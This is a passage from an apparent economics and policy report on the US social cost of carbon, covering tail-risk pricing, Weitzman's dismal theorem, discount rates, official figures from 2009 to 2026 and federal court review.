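The 95th-percentile value is seriously limited as a measure of catastrophe because it shows only where the worst 5 per cent of results begin, not how bad they get. If every result above $65 had been ten times higher, the average would have risen sharply, but the 95th-percentile value would still have been $65. The group also did not derive it from any estimate of how much people dislike risk. The value depends heavily on which models are pooled. PAGE alone gave $113 and DICE alone $58, while FUND, which left catastrophe out, lowered the combined figure.

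EPA's 2023 report accounts for risk aversion within the calculation, rather than through a separate value among its main figures. It gives more weight to losses in futures where people are poorer. This method is better in principle because the estimate depends on how large the worst losses are, but it still omits any losses that the damage functions leave out.

### Adding tipping points

In 2010 the working group knew that its models might miss tipping points, and it published estimates of how likely they were. The estimates came from Elmar Kriegler and colleagues, who had asked specialists in 2005 and 2006 for the probability of several such events. For a further 3 to 5°C of warming by 2100, the averaged ranges were 18 to 67 per cent for a reorganisation of the Atlantic currents that warm Europe, 33 to 88 per cent for the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet and 41 to 94 per cent for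 the dieback of the Amazon rainforest. These probabilities are far higher than the chances of catastrophe in DICE or PAGE.

The group pointed out that the two sets of numbers measure different things. Crossing a tipping point might not cause an economic catastrophe, or might not cause one soon. The specialists thought an ice sheet would take at least 300 years to collapse. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, a loss of $1 trillion 300 years from now has a present value of about $140 million. Even at 2 per cent, it is about $2.6 billion.

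*Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system* (2021), by Simon Dietz, James Rising, Thomas Stoerk and Gernot Wagner, is the best-known attempt to put tipping points into the SCC. They took the eight tipping points that economists had already modelled in separate papers, including thawing permafrost, the ice sheets, the Atlantic currents and the Indian monsoon. They rebuilt each as a module of a single integrated assessment model, which covers damage from temperature and sea level in 180 countries, and compared the SCC with and without the modules. Together the tipping points raised the SCC by about 25 per cent on average. Permafrost and methane frozen beneath the sea floor had the largest effects, because both would release more greenhouse gas and add to warming everywhere. The study also estimated about a 10 per cent chance that tipping points would more than double the SCC.

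An increase of 25 per cent is smaller than the effect of many ordinary modelling choices. EPA's estimate for 2020, for example, rises by nearly 60 per cent, from $120 to $190, when the starting discount rate falls from 2.5 to 2 per cent. The Energy Department's view is therefore defensible if only the average increase is considered. The one-in-ten chance of a doubling is harder to reconcile with that view. Dietz and his co-authors also thought their numbers were probably too low, because the literature they drew on left out some tipping points and most of the ways one tipping point can trigger another.

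In 2022 Steve Keen, Timothy Lenton and others rejected the result because it implied that tipping points would reduce world consumption by only about 1.4 per cent at 6°C of warming, which they thought impossible to reconcile with the science. Lenton had led much of the research that identified the tipping points. The objection is mainly to the damage estimates that Dietz and his co-authors took from earlier work. Even a model that represents the collapse of an ice sheet in detail may calculate the economic loss with an equation that nobody has tested on anything similar.

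### Weitzman's dismal theorem

All these methods assume that the calculation has an answer, even if the data are poor. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that it may not. His result, which he called the "dismal theorem", concerns the value today of one extra unit of consumption guaranteed in the future. Economists need this value to compare future losses with present costs.

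1. Let C be future consumption after climate damage, with today's level set at 1. The poorer people are, the more an extra dollar is worth to them. A standard formula puts its worth at 1/C^η, where η measures aversion to risk. Weitzman took 2 as a plausible value. If consumption fell to a tenth of today's level, an extra dollar would then be worth 100 times as much as it is now.
2. Write y for the natural logarithm of C, so that a large negative y means a disaster. If y followed a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve) with a known spread, extreme disasters would be so rare that the average worth of the extra dollar would be finite. A normal variable lands more than three standard deviations above its mean only 0.13 per cent of the time, as Conte and Kelly (2021) note, and the probability falls ever faster beyond that point.
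3. Nobody knows the spread. Economists have to infer it from a limited number of past observations, and few of those are disasters. Once they allow for their uncertainty about the spread, the normal distribution turns into another one, called Student's t. The two look almost the same in the middle, but Student's t has a fat tail, which means that the probability of an extreme outcome falls only as a power of its size, such as 1/y¹⁰. More data make the tail thinner without ever making it thin.
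4. The average worth of the extra dollar is the sum, over all outcomes, of its worth in each outcome times the probability of that outcome. As y falls, the worth grows exponentially while the probability shrinks only as a power. The worth wins, and the sum grows without limit.

The infinity comes from outcomes that nobody could live through. With η = 2 and a tail that shrinks as 1/y¹⁰, the worth times the tail term is about 0.002 at y = −5, about 0.05 at y = −10 and about 23,000 at y = −20. But at y = −5 consumption has already fallen to 0.7 per cent of today's level, and at y = −20 it has fallen to about two billionths of it. People would have died long before then.

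Weitzman set a floor on consumption and tied it to a quantity, λ, that resembles the value of a statistical life. λ measures how much consumption society would give up to reduce the risk of its own destruction, just as the value of a statistical life measures what a person would give up to reduce the risk of dying. With η = 2, the floor is 1/(1 + λ) of today's consumption. For a single human life, λ is roughly 100 times a year's consumption, so the floor is about 1 per cent. For the survival of civilisation, λ is presumably much larger. If it is 1,000, the floor is about 0.1 per cent.

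The answer is now finite, but it depends on λ. At a floor of 1 per cent, an extra dollar in the worst case is worth about 10,000 times what it is worth today, and at 0.1 per cent about a million times. Weitzman thought economists could at best hope to know λ to within a factor of ten, and a tenfold change in λ changes the weight on the worst case by a factor of about 100. Under the theorem, the average value of the extra dollar rises without limit as λ does. In practice, the choice of bound may largely determine the result, which would matter at least as much to a jury pricing an AI catastrophe.

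The working group's 2010 calculation set a bound of this kind by capping climate sensitivity at 10°C. Weitzman had estimated from 22 published studies that there was a roughly 1 per cent chance of a higher value. When he included possible releases of methane and carbon dioxide from warming soils and the sea bed, he estimated a 5 per cent chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually warm the planet by more than 10°C, and a 1 per cent chance of more than 20°C. He called these numbers "wildly uncertain". The group discussed his theorem, noted that other economists had found premiums for catastrophic risk ranging from modest to very large, and left the matter to further research.

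### Nordhaus's reply and Weitzman's response

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, accepted the mathematics of the dismal theorem but disputed how often it applies. He compared the problem to writing a building code for an earthquake zone. Planners might decide how far from a fault to allow houses by considering earthquakes that happen once in 100 years, then 1,000, then 10,000. Usually the recommended distance levels off, because the rarer earthquakes are worse but not enough worse to change the plan. The theorem describes a case in which the distance keeps growing without limit, so there is no best plan.

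For that to happen, Nordhaus argued, the harm from losing consumption must grow without limit as consumption approaches zero, and the tail must be fat enough that the probability shrinks no faster than the harm grows. In his simple example, the probability density of very low consumption is proportional to C^k, where C is consumption, so a smaller k means a fatter tail. The expected loss is finite whenever k + 2 is greater than the measure of risk aversion. With risk aversion of 2.5 and k of 1.5, it is finite even though the tail is fat, but with risk aversion of 3.5 and k of 1, it is infinite. Nordhaus wrote that the average worth of an extra dollar, the quantity in Weitzman's theorem, is also finite in the first case, but by his own formula it is exactly on the borderline and therefore infinite. Weitzman had also assumed a fat tail for the logarithm of consumption, which makes ruin far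 more likely than a similar tail for consumption itself.

Nordhaus thought the condition on harm was unrealistic. Suppose an asteroid might hit the Earth and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. Someone who treats zero consumption as infinitely bad would have to pay, even if the chance of impact were one in ten billion or far smaller. Societies accept tiny risks of ruin when removing them would be extremely expensive.

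Nordhaus also tried to show that the relevant tails are too thin to trigger the theorem. Ice cores from Vostok in Antarctica record carbon dioxide and temperature over 400,000 years. The two rise together partly because warming releases carbon dioxide, so a simple comparison exaggerates climate sensitivity. He therefore treated the result, about 12°C, as an upper limit. For economic losses, he looked at 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output per person fell by at least 15 per cent in about 11 per cent of the ten-year periods, and by more than half in about 1 per cent.

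The ice cores are stronger evidence than the national accounts. When individual countries lost half their output, the rest of the world could still trade with them, send aid and take in refugees. If every country lost that much at once, there would be no unaffected countries to help. The national accounts also contain no global collapse, so they provide little evidence of how likely one is.

Nordhaus's most useful point for pricing is that the theorem describes how bad the future might be, whereas a cost-benefit analysis measures how much a particular action would improve it. If no available action could prevent the very worst outcomes, they do not affect the choice of action, even if their expected cost is infinite. Similarly, a price per tonne of carbon depends on what emitting that tonne changes.

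Weitzman (2009) had already answered an earlier version of this critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*. He conceded that an economist can easily remove the infinity by capping the harm, cutting off the tail or setting a minimum level of consumption. But the result is then a large finite number that depends on where the economist sets the limit, and there is little evidence for choosing one limit over another. He also pointed out that Nordhaus's own models used the same formula for risk aversion, so if it gives absurd answers at extreme losses, that counts against those models as well.

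Another of his examples was the choice of damage function. In DICE, warming destroys a percentage of output, so a richer world can largely make up for a hotter climate by consuming more. If damage instead subtracts directly from welfare, greater wealth compensates much less. The data for small amounts of warming don't favour either version, yet when researchers put a version of the second into DICE, the optimal emissions cuts were considerably deeper, even without uncertainty in the model.

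Nordhaus had the stronger argument on one technical point. Weitzman had averaged the upper limits of the 22 studies of climate sensitivity, and Nordhaus showed that this overstates the chance of extreme warming if the studies are even partly independent, because combining independent evidence should narrow the range. Weitzman conceded the point in principle but thought that most of the studies were rival models, not repeated measurements. He added that a 2 per cent chance of such extreme warming would worry him nearly as much as a 5 per cent chance.

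Nordhaus and Weitzman ended up with similar views. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, found no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies. Weitzman did not want to abandon it either, but he wanted economists to report results for many different assumptions about extremes and to admit when the answer depends on those assumptions. That is reasonable advice for a government, which can publish a range, as the working group did, but it is less helpful to anyone who needs a single figure.

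### Pindyck's survey of experts

Pindyck, whose criticism of the models' damage functions applies most strongly at high temperatures, tried to price extreme outcomes without using those functions. In *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited* (2019) he surveyed economists and climate scientists. He asked how likely various losses of world output, including a loss of 20 per cent or more, would be if countries did little to cut emissions, and how far emissions would have to fall to avert a loss that large. He then divided the present value of the averted damage by the number of tonnes by which emissions would have to fall. For example, if averting the extreme outcome were worth $100 trillion and required cutting emissions by 500 billion tonnes, the price would be $200 a tonne.

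The experts' answers implied a social cost of carbon of $200 a tonne or more, with wide variation between experts. Removing outliers and keeping only the experts who were most confident in their answers lowered the figure to between $80 and $100, still well above the official one at the time.

His figure is an average over all the tonnes of emissions that would have to be cut, whereas the usual SCC is the damage from one additional tonne. An average is better suited to sharing out responsibility for a large risk among many contributors than to valuing one small rule. The method also makes the uncertainty easier to see, because a reader can look at the probability each expert gave instead of searching for it in a damage function. But the experts had no more experience of a 20 per cent loss of world output than the modellers did, and their confidence does not show that they were right.

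### What the official figure leaves out

The 2010 figures were averages over many model runs and mostly reflected moderate harm. At the central discount rate, more than half of DICE's value came from years with no more than 3°C of warming. DICE added a fixed supplement for catastrophe, PAGE treated it as an event that occurred in some runs, and FUND left it out.

Quiggin (2018), in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, attributes about half of the expected welfare loss from climate change, or even more, to outcomes the IPCC calls "extremely unlikely", with a probability of 5 per cent or less. He notes that most of the risks people insure against, such as car crashes, are just as unlikely in any one year. His share is higher than the minimum shares in the PAGE and DICE results partly because he measures welfare, so a dollar lost counts for more in a world made poor by catastrophe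 than in a rich one. The working group's averages gave every dollar lost in a given year the same weight.

EPA's newer method gives catastrophe more room in its treatment of risk aversion, but its sectoral damage functions have no equivalent of PAGE's random disasters. EPA's *Updated Estimates of the Social Cost of Carbon and Other Greenhouse Gases* (2024) describes every existing estimate as a partial measure of the damage. According to *Technical Elements*, a guide to the figures, EPA counts effects on health, energy use, labour productivity, farming and coasts. It omits tipping points and effects on water supply, infectious disease, wildlife and national security. The experts who reviewed EPA's report before publication considered it solid but thought it left out a lot, according to JD Supra's summary (2023).

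EPA's omissions partly support the description of the SCC as a price for moderate harm. EPA does not quantify tipping points or threats to national security, which account for much of the catastrophic risk. But it also omits water shortages and infectious disease, which are ordinary harms. The official figure covers the moderate harms that economists have been able to measure, and little of the increase from $51 to $190 a tonne comes from any new allowance for catastrophe.

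## How discount rates and geographic scope changed the official figure, 2008 to 2026

In 2019, under President Trump, the Environmental Protection Agency priced a tonne of carbon dioxide at between $1 and $8. In 2021, under President Biden, the central federal figure was $51. Both administrations used the same models and the same assumptions about climate and economic growth. They differed over the discount rate and over whether to count harm to the whole world or only to the United States.

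### Discounting over a century

At a discount rate of 7 per cent, a loss of $1 trillion a century from now has a present value of about $1.2 billion, because that amount invested at 7 per cent would grow to $1 trillion in 100 years. The present value is $52 billion at 3 per cent and $138 billion at 2 per cent, which is about 120 times the value at 7 per cent. For a loss ten years away, the values at 2 and 7 per cent differ by a factor of only 1.6. The choice of rate therefore matters much more for carbon than it would for an AI catastrophe expected within a decade.

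Economists often build up the rate from a formula that the British mathematician Frank Ramsey published in 1928:

r = ρ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate and g is the yearly growth in consumption per person. The pure rate of time preference, ρ, is how much less people's wellbeing counts each year just because it comes later. η measures how quickly an extra dollar falls in value as people get richer, and it also measures risk aversion in Weitzman's theorem. If η is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and if η is 2, a quarter as much. The formula discounts future losses partly because people are impatient and partly because our descendants will probably be richer than we are.

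The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon reviewed the values in use before it chose its own rates in 2010. Nicholas Stern, who led a review of climate economics for the British government in 2006, set ρ at 0.1 per cent, η at 1 and growth at 1.3 per cent, which gives a discount rate of 1.4 per cent. Nordhaus set ρ at 1.5 per cent and η at 2 in the 2007 version of DICE, which would give 4.1 per cent with Stern's growth rate. Even with no disagreement about the climate, a loss of $1 trillion in 100 years is worth about $249 billion today at 1.4 per cent and $18 billion at 4.1 per cent. *Trends and biases in the social cost of carbon*, a statistical analysis of published estimates, found that raising ρ by one percentage point lowers the estimate by $112 per tonne of carbon, or about $31 per tonne of carbon dioxide.

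Economists who base the discount rate on market rates argue that a government should not spend money on the distant future if ordinary investment would do more for the people living then. Suppose it could spend $138 billion today to prevent a $1 trillion loss in 100 years. At a discount rate of 2 per cent, the spending would just break even. Invested at 5 per cent a year, the same money would grow to about $18 trillion, enough to compensate the victims many times over. But, as the working group acknowledged, nobody guarantees that the money will be set aside for them.

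Other economists start from what the present generation owes to later ones. Ramsey thought it "ethically indefensible" to give people's wellbeing less weight because they live later, a view that implies a ρ of zero. Stern allowed a small positive value because a cataclysm might leave no later generations to benefit. His critics objected that people who valued the future as he did would save 93 per cent of their income, which nobody does. Stern replied that the implied savings rate is lower after allowing for technical progress. But in 2008 he accepted that there was a case for an η of 1.5 to 2, which would raise his discount rate above 2 per cent.

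Market rates vary, so choosing a discount rate from them still requires judgement. The working group relied mainly on market evidence and calculated that US Treasury notes had returned about 2.7 per cent a year after tax and inflation, while shares had returned about 5 per cent. It chose 3 per cent as its central rate, close to the return on Treasury notes. It also included 5 per cent in case climate damage, like the return on shares, tends to be largest when the economy is doing well.

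The third rate, 2.5 per cent, allowed for uncertainty about future interest rates, which lowers the effective rate over long periods. Suppose the right rate for the next century is equally likely to be 1 or 5 per cent. A $1 trillion loss in 100 years is worth $370 billion today at 1 per cent and $8 billion at 5 per cent, for an average of $189 billion. A constant rate of about 1.7 per cent, well below the 3 per cent midpoint, would give the same value.

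The group did not use 7 per cent, although the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), in its 2003 guidance on cost-benefit analysis (Circular A-4), had told federal agencies to use both 3 and 7 per cent as standard. The 7 per cent rate reflects the pre-tax return on private capital and suits regulations that displace business investment. The 3 per cent rate suits regulations that mainly affect what consumers can buy. The group thought a consumer rate was right because the three climate models express damage as lost consumption. OMB also allowed agencies to test an even lower rate when a rule has important effects on later generations. According to EPA, OMB agreed in 2015 that 7 per cent was not appropriate for comparing costs across generations.

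### Global and domestic scope

Most of the damage from a tonne emitted in the United States falls on other countries. In one fuel economy rule issued before the working group began, the Department of Transportation gave a domestic figure of $2 a tonne and a global figure of $33. The working group found few estimates of the American share. In the FUND model, it was 7 to 10 per cent of the total at discount rates of 2.5 or 3 per cent. If every country lost the same fraction of its output, the American share would equal the United States' share of the world economy, then about 23 per cent. The group told agencies that wanted a domestic value to use 7 to 23 per cent of the global one, which would have reduced its central 2010 figure of $21 to between $1.50 and $4.90. It called this range "highly speculative".

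The group used the global figure in its main estimates because emissions from every country mix in the same atmosphere. If ten identical countries share equally the $50 of damage from each tonne, a country that counts only its own losses will spend no more than $5 to avoid emitting a tonne. If all ten do this, they will emit far more than they would if they acted together. A country that counts the whole $50 may persuade the others to do the same, and it benefits from their cuts. This reciprocity argument is probably the strongest one based on American interests, but it depends on a prediction about how other governments will respond.

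EPA adds that climate damage abroad affects Americans directly. About 9 million US citizens live in other countries, and American companies had $6.15 trillion invested abroad at the end of 2020. When floods hit Thailand in 2011, the American company Western Digital lost $199 million and its hard drive shipments fell by 51 per cent. US car makers also had to cut production. The models behind the domestic figures left out most of these effects.

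The case for a domestic figure is that American consumers and companies pay for the regulations, so their government should show whether the benefits to them justify the cost. A rule that costs Americans $100 and prevents $10 of damage at home and $80 abroad is a form of foreign aid, and voters might reasonably want to know that. The 2003 circular told agencies to focus on effects on US citizens and residents and to report any international effects separately. The Congressional Research Service notes that some critics also doubt that other countries will reciprocate.

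Foreign damage that spreads to the United States justifies a higher domestic figure, but it does not by itself justify counting every foreign loss in full. Western Digital's loss, for example, was only a small part of what the floods cost Thailand. EPA argues that no available model can separate out the part that reaches Americans, so the global figure is a useful substitute. A better model could overturn this practical argument. The other argument for counting all the damage is moral. It holds that harm to a foreigner matters as much as harm to an American, which climate economics cannot settle. The working group did not take this idea very far, and declined to give extra weight to losses in poor countries.

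### The official values from 2009 to 2025

Before 2010, each agency chose its own figure. The working group found that in 2008 the Department of Energy used a domestic range of $0 to $20 in one rule, while EPA published preliminary global averages of $40 and $68. The table lists the shared figures that followed and the changes in guidance that affected them. Dollar figures in different rows are directly comparable only if they have the same emission year and dollar year.

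| Date and source | Price per tonne | Emission year | Dollar year | Discount rate | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, interim federal values | $5 to $55, central value $19 | 2007 | 2006 | About 3% and 5% | Global |
| February 2010, working group | $5, $21 and $35, plus a high value of $65 | 2010 | 2007 | 5%, 3% and 2.5%; high value at 3% | Global |
| 2013 update, as it stood in 2016 | Central value about $42 | 2020 | 2007 | 3% | Global |
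| 2017 order, as EPA applied it in 2019 | $1 and $8 | Years covered by the rule | 2016 | 7% and 3% | Domestic |
| February 2021, working group | $14, $51 and $76, plus a high value of $152 | 2020 | 2020 | 5%, 3% and 2.5%; high value at 3% | Global |
| 2023, revised Circular A-4 | No price of its own | – | – | 2% for long-term effects | Global for greenhouse gases |
| December 2023, EPA | $120, $190 and $340 | 2020 | 2020 | Starting at 2.5%, 2% and 1.5% | Global |
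| January 2025 order | Working group's figures withdrawn | – | – | 2003 circular: 3% and 7% | Global effects reported separately |

Trump's Executive Order 13783, in March 2017, disbanded the working group and told agencies to follow the 2003 circular on discount rates and geographic scope. EPA then counted only physical damage within the United States and used rates of 3 and 7 per cent. It still reported global values and a rate of 2.5 per cent as checks on its main results. The Congressional Research Service found that the resulting lower estimates contributed to several rules that repealed or revised those of earlier administrations.

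On 20 January 2021, Biden signed Executive Order 13990, which revived the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases and gave it 30 days to publish interim figures. The group went back to its 2016 values and adjusted them only for inflation. It thought newer evidence supported a discount rate below 3 per cent, and said agencies could also test rates below 2.5 per cent. It promised a full update by January 2022, but was still working on it when the EPA published its own report (EPA 2023) in December 2023 with new standards for the oil and gas industry.

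OMB also revised Circular A-4 in 2023, replacing the standard discount rates of 3 and 7 per cent with 2 per cent for long-term effects. The new version still treated effects on US citizens and residents as the normal focus of an analysis, but it listed circumstances in which agencies should consider counting effects on foreigners, such as when doing so might encourage other countries to cut their own pollution. It also cited the working group's reasons for using global damage.

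### How much of each change came from new evidence

Comparing figures that use the same discount rate and geographic scope can isolate the effect of new research. For a tonne emitted in 2030, with worldwide damage discounted at 2.5 per cent, the official figure rose from about $61 in 2010 to $89 in the 2021 report and $140 in EPA's 2023 report, all in 2020 dollars. The first increase came from the 2013 update of the three models, which left the discount rates unchanged. The second came mostly from EPA's new method, though part of it reflects a change in discounting, because EPA's rate started at 2.5 per cent and then declined, and EPA also allowed for risk aversion. Improved models and data therefore roughly doubled the figure in 13 years.

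The fall in 2017 involved no new research on climate damage. With the discount rate held at 3 per cent, the change of scope alone reduced the central figure from about $50 to about $8, and raising the rate to 7 per cent reduced it further to $1. (The comparison is approximate, because the dollar years differ and the emission years may too.) The return to $51 in 2021 also involved no new estimate of damage. If courts had been awarding damages at the official central figure, a company that emitted a million tonnes would have owed at most $8 million in 2019 and $51 million two years later for the same harm. A government can revise a rule when its policy changes, but a defendant who has paid a final judgment usually can't get the money back.

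The increase from $51 to $190 came from both new research and lower discount rates. The working group's figure was $51 at 3 per cent and $76 at 2.5 per cent. EPA's was $120 at a starting rate of 2.5 per cent and $190 at 2 per cent. If the changes are taken in that order, the new method accounts for the $44 step from $76 to $120, a little under a third of the $139 increase, and the lower rates account for the rest.

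Rennert, Errickson and colleagues (2022), in *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, made a more careful comparison. These researchers, who built GIVE, started with the 2016 version of DICE, which gave $44 a tonne, and replaced one component at a time:

1. New projections of population, income and emissions, a new climate model and a discounting method that started at 3 per cent raised the figure to $59.
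2. New damage functions raised it to $80.
3. Lowering the starting discount rate to 2 per cent raised it to $185.

By this count, the lower discount rate accounted for 74 per cent of the increase, the damage functions for 15 per cent and the other changes for 11 per cent. However, these shares depend on the order of the steps. Lowering the rate multiplied the figure by about 2.3, and the earlier steps together multiplied it by about 1.8. If the effects simply multiply, lowering the rate first would have raised the figure from $44 to about $102 and accounted for only about 41 per cent of the increase. The lower rate and the new research both had large effects, and on this assumption each made the other's effect larger in dollars.

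The lower discount rate also had some evidence behind it. Rennert and colleagues note that inflation-adjusted interest rates had fallen substantially over several decades, and that 2 per cent was close to the typical answer in a survey of academic economists. They represented the change by lowering ρ from 0.8 to 0.2 per cent and η from 1.57 to 1.24. With growth of about 1.4 per cent a year, the Ramsey formula gives roughly 3 per cent for the first pair of values and 2 per cent for the second. An economist who takes the rate from markets would therefore have had reason to lower it without changing their view of what people today owe future generations. The evidence for a 2 per cent rate concerns saving and borrowing, so it can't show whether a carbon price should include harm to foreigners.

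### The 2025 order and memo

Trump abolished the official figures again on his first day back in office. In Executive Order 14154, *Unleashing American Energy* (2025), he disbanded the working group and withdrew its 2021 report, along with any estimates based on its work. He said the calculation was marked by "logical deficiencies, a poor basis in empirical science, politicization" and the lack of a foundation in legislation. He gave EPA 60 days to issue guidance and required it to consider eliminating the SCC from all federal permitting and regulatory decisions. Until then, agencies were to follow the 2003 circular.

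Trump also argued in the order that using the SCC makes American companies less competitive, so that less efficient foreign energy producers gain business and do more harm to the environment. Production can move abroad when only one country regulates, and an agency should account for this by subtracting the extra foreign emissions from the tonnes its rule prevents. But this shift is not a reason to lower the estimate of damage per tonne. The argument also treats foreign emissions as a harm, which is in tension with the order's preference for domestic effects.

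EPA announced that it was revisiting the figure, and Administrator Lee Zeldin accused the Biden administration of using it to advance a climate agenda at great cost. The White House issued the detailed guidance on 5 May 2025 in memo M-25-27, written by Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of the OMB office that reviews federal regulations. In *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, Clark (2025) told agencies that the government would no longer maintain a uniform estimate. He expected the cases in which they needed to put a dollar value on emissions to be "few to none".

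An agency now had to first check whether a statute required it to consider greenhouse gases. If none did, it was to remove them from its regulations and guidance. If one did, it was to do the minimum the statute required and count only domestic effects, unless the law demanded more. Clark knew of no Supreme Court decision that required agencies to measure emissions or price their effects. If an appeals court required either, the agency was to consult the Justice Department about nonacquiescence, which means declining to follow an appeals court's interpretation in later cases. Even agencies that measured emissions because of such rulings were not to price them, since the uncertainties were "too great".

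Clark listed eight of these uncertainties. Several concern forecasts, such as those for economic growth, population and technology. Others concern the links between climate and economic harm, or the effect of emissions on regulated American companies. The first is whether and how much human emissions are changing the climate, which almost no climate scientist would call an open question in those terms. The last is the choice of discount rate, although OMB prescribes discount rates for other regulations' costs and benefits.

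Clark's best argument is that a very uncertain dollar figure can mislead people when it appears beside costs that are much better known. Pindyck had made a similar complaint about false precision. But Clark's remedy of leaving the damage unpriced counts it as zero in the total, which is a larger error unless the damage is close to zero. All four of the working group's 2021 values were above zero, and a federal appeals court had rejected a value of zero in 2008. The new policy relied on "feelings, not facts", according to the economist Michael Greenstone, whom Friedman quoted in the *New York Times*.

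An AI developer could use Clark's argument in a damages case, where it would be stronger because the plaintiff has to prove the amount. A court that finds the evidence too uncertain can properly award nothing, whereas an agency that leaves out an uncertain benefit makes its analysis less complete.

### The repeal of the endangerment finding

In February 2026 EPA repealed the endangerment finding, its 2009 conclusion that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, and with it all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026) reports EPA's estimate that the repeal would add 8.3 billion tonnes of emissions between 2027 and 2055. The repeal was one of EPA's largest climate decisions, but the agency put no dollar value on the resulting climate damage. It also left out the health effects of other vehicle pollutants, saying it needed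 more confidence in the estimates.

When EPA adopted the most recent of these standards in 2024, it priced both kinds of harm and estimated net benefits of $2 trillion from the standards for cars and lighter trucks and $280 billion from those for heavy vehicles, in 2022 dollars. In 2026 it estimated that the effect of removing the standards would range from a net loss of $180 billion to a net gain of $920 billion, in 2024 dollars. The two sets of results also differ because EPA changed its assumptions about fuel prices, tax credits and demand for electric vehicles.

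EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) claimed savings of more than $1.3 trillion, about $1.1 trillion of it from cheaper vehicles and the rest from chargers and related equipment people would no longer need. It did not mention the extra fuel drivers would need. Guillén and Chemnick (2026), in *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback*, found almost $1.5 trillion of costs in the rule itself, mostly for fuel, repairs, insurance and congestion. On EPA's main assumptions, the repeal's costs therefore exceeded its savings even before counting climate damage. The repeal had a net benefit when EPA assumed lower oil prices or counted only the first two and a half years of a vehicle's fuel costs.

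A carbon price could change the result even in the most favourable case. The 8,300 million tonnes would cause $66 billion of damage at $8 a tonne, $423 billion at $51 and about $1.6 trillion at $190. The $920 billion gain would exceed the damage at the first two prices, but at $190 the result would be a net loss of more than $650 billion. The break-even price is about $111 a tonne. These figures are rough because they ignore inflation between the dollar years, the higher price of later emissions and the discounting of future damage to the present.

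Resources for the Future (2026), the institute behind GIVE, analyzed the standards more fully, but only for cars and light trucks. It estimated that up to 2050 the repeal would raise manufacturers' profits by $864 billion, cost consumers $170 billion because of higher fuel bills, and cause $1.4 trillion of climate damage, for a net loss of about $710 billion. The estimate depends on the institute's model of the car market as well as on the carbon price. It leaves out air pollution, and including it would probably increase the loss.

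According to Resources for the Future, EPA said it omitted climate damage because the repeal's effect on global temperature would be smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates. The institute replied that many small changes add up, and that an analyst should include the uncertainty instead of dropping the effect. That seems right, because almost any single rule, company or power station has too small an effect on global temperature to detect. Economists developed a price per tonne partly to value effects that small.

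The damage estimate may matter little to whether the repeal survives in court. Guillén and Chemnick report that EPA based its decision on its reading of the Clean Air Act, not on a challenge to climate science, and said it did not rely on the Energy Department's 2025 review. EPA argued, among other things, that the act covers only pollution with local or regional effects.

### States that wrote the figure into their own rules

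A state law that refers to a federal estimate stays in force even if a president withdraws the estimate. Under Washington State's Clean Energy Transformation Act of 2019, electricity companies must use the working group's 2016 figures, at a discount rate of 2.5 per cent, when they plan their supply. New York and Illinois used the federal figure in 2016 to help set payments to nuclear power stations for avoiding emissions. Rennert and colleagues list such payments and electricity planning among the state uses of the SCC, and add that Germany, Canada and Mexico have used it in environmental decisions. Minnesota developed its own carbon price for electricity planning through a hearing before an administrative law judge.

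## How federal courts have reviewed the figure

Federal judges have decided whether particular agencies had to price carbon and whose losses they could count in doing so. Each case concerned a specific rule or permit, so the rulings depend heavily on the statute and on the reasons the agency gave at the time.

### Whether an agency must price carbon at all

The main authority for requiring an agency to price carbon is the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Center for Biological Diversity v. NHTSA* (2008). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets fuel economy standards. Congress had told it to set them at the "maximum feasible" level after considering technology, economics, other vehicle standards and the country's need to save energy. For light trucks, NHTSA added fuel-saving technology to each manufacturer's fleet until the cost of the next improvement equaled its value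 in fuel savings and other benefits. Leaving out a benefit under this method weakens the standard. NHTSA left out the benefit of lower carbon dioxide emissions, saying that published estimates of its value varied too widely.

Before the comment period closed, environmental groups proposed values from $3 to $26.50 a tonne. Several of them had used $50 per tonne of carbon, as had a National Academy of Sciences committee whose work NHTSA relied on elsewhere. That is $13.60 per tonne of carbon dioxide, because a tonne of carbon produces about 3.7 tonnes of the gas. NHTSA misread one group's $50 as a price for carbon dioxide, making it seem almost four times as high as it was. The judges found that NHTSA had not explained why it considered the range "extremely wide" when so many commenters agreed on one number.

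They also pointed out that NHTSA had put dollar values on other uncertain effects, such as noise, congestion and energy security. Leaving out a value for carbon could have changed the standard. The Union of Concerned Scientists had calculated that a price of $50 per tonne of carbon would raise the 2011 targets by 0.4 to 1.1 miles per gallon, compared with NHTSA's total increase of 1.5 miles per gallon between 2008 and 2011.

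At the hearing, NHTSA's lawyer conceded that the range of values began at $3 per tonne of carbon, but insisted that assigning no value to the emissions, as the agency had done, was different from assigning a value of zero. The judges saw no difference, because NHTSA had not accounted for the emissions anywhere in its analysis, in dollars or in words. They ordered the agency to include a monetary value but let it choose the amount. Three dollars per tonne of carbon is about 82 cents per tonne of carbon dioxide, so NHTSA might have complied with a very low price if it could have defended one.

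The judges agreed with NHTSA that the fuel economy statute neither required nor prohibited setting standards by weighing costs against benefits in dollars. But they said an agency that chose this method could not "put a thumb on the scale" by undervaluing the benefits.

The judges were much more forgiving elsewhere in the same opinion. NHTSA had refused to count weight reduction as a fuel-saving measure for trucks under 5,000 pounds, although the study it relied on put the break-even point for safety at about 3,900 pounds. It had added a margin of roughly 1,000 pounds, borrowed from a different calculation in the study. The judges called this a close question but accepted NHTSA's choice. The agency could therefore use a rough number if it gave a reason, but it needed a good reason to leave a number out.

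A federal trial judge in Colorado applied similar reasoning to a coal mine in *High Country Conservation Advocates v. U.S. Forest Service* (2014). The case arose under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires agencies to study and disclose a project's environmental effects before approving it. NEPA does not require a cost-benefit analysis or prevent an agency from approving a harmful project.

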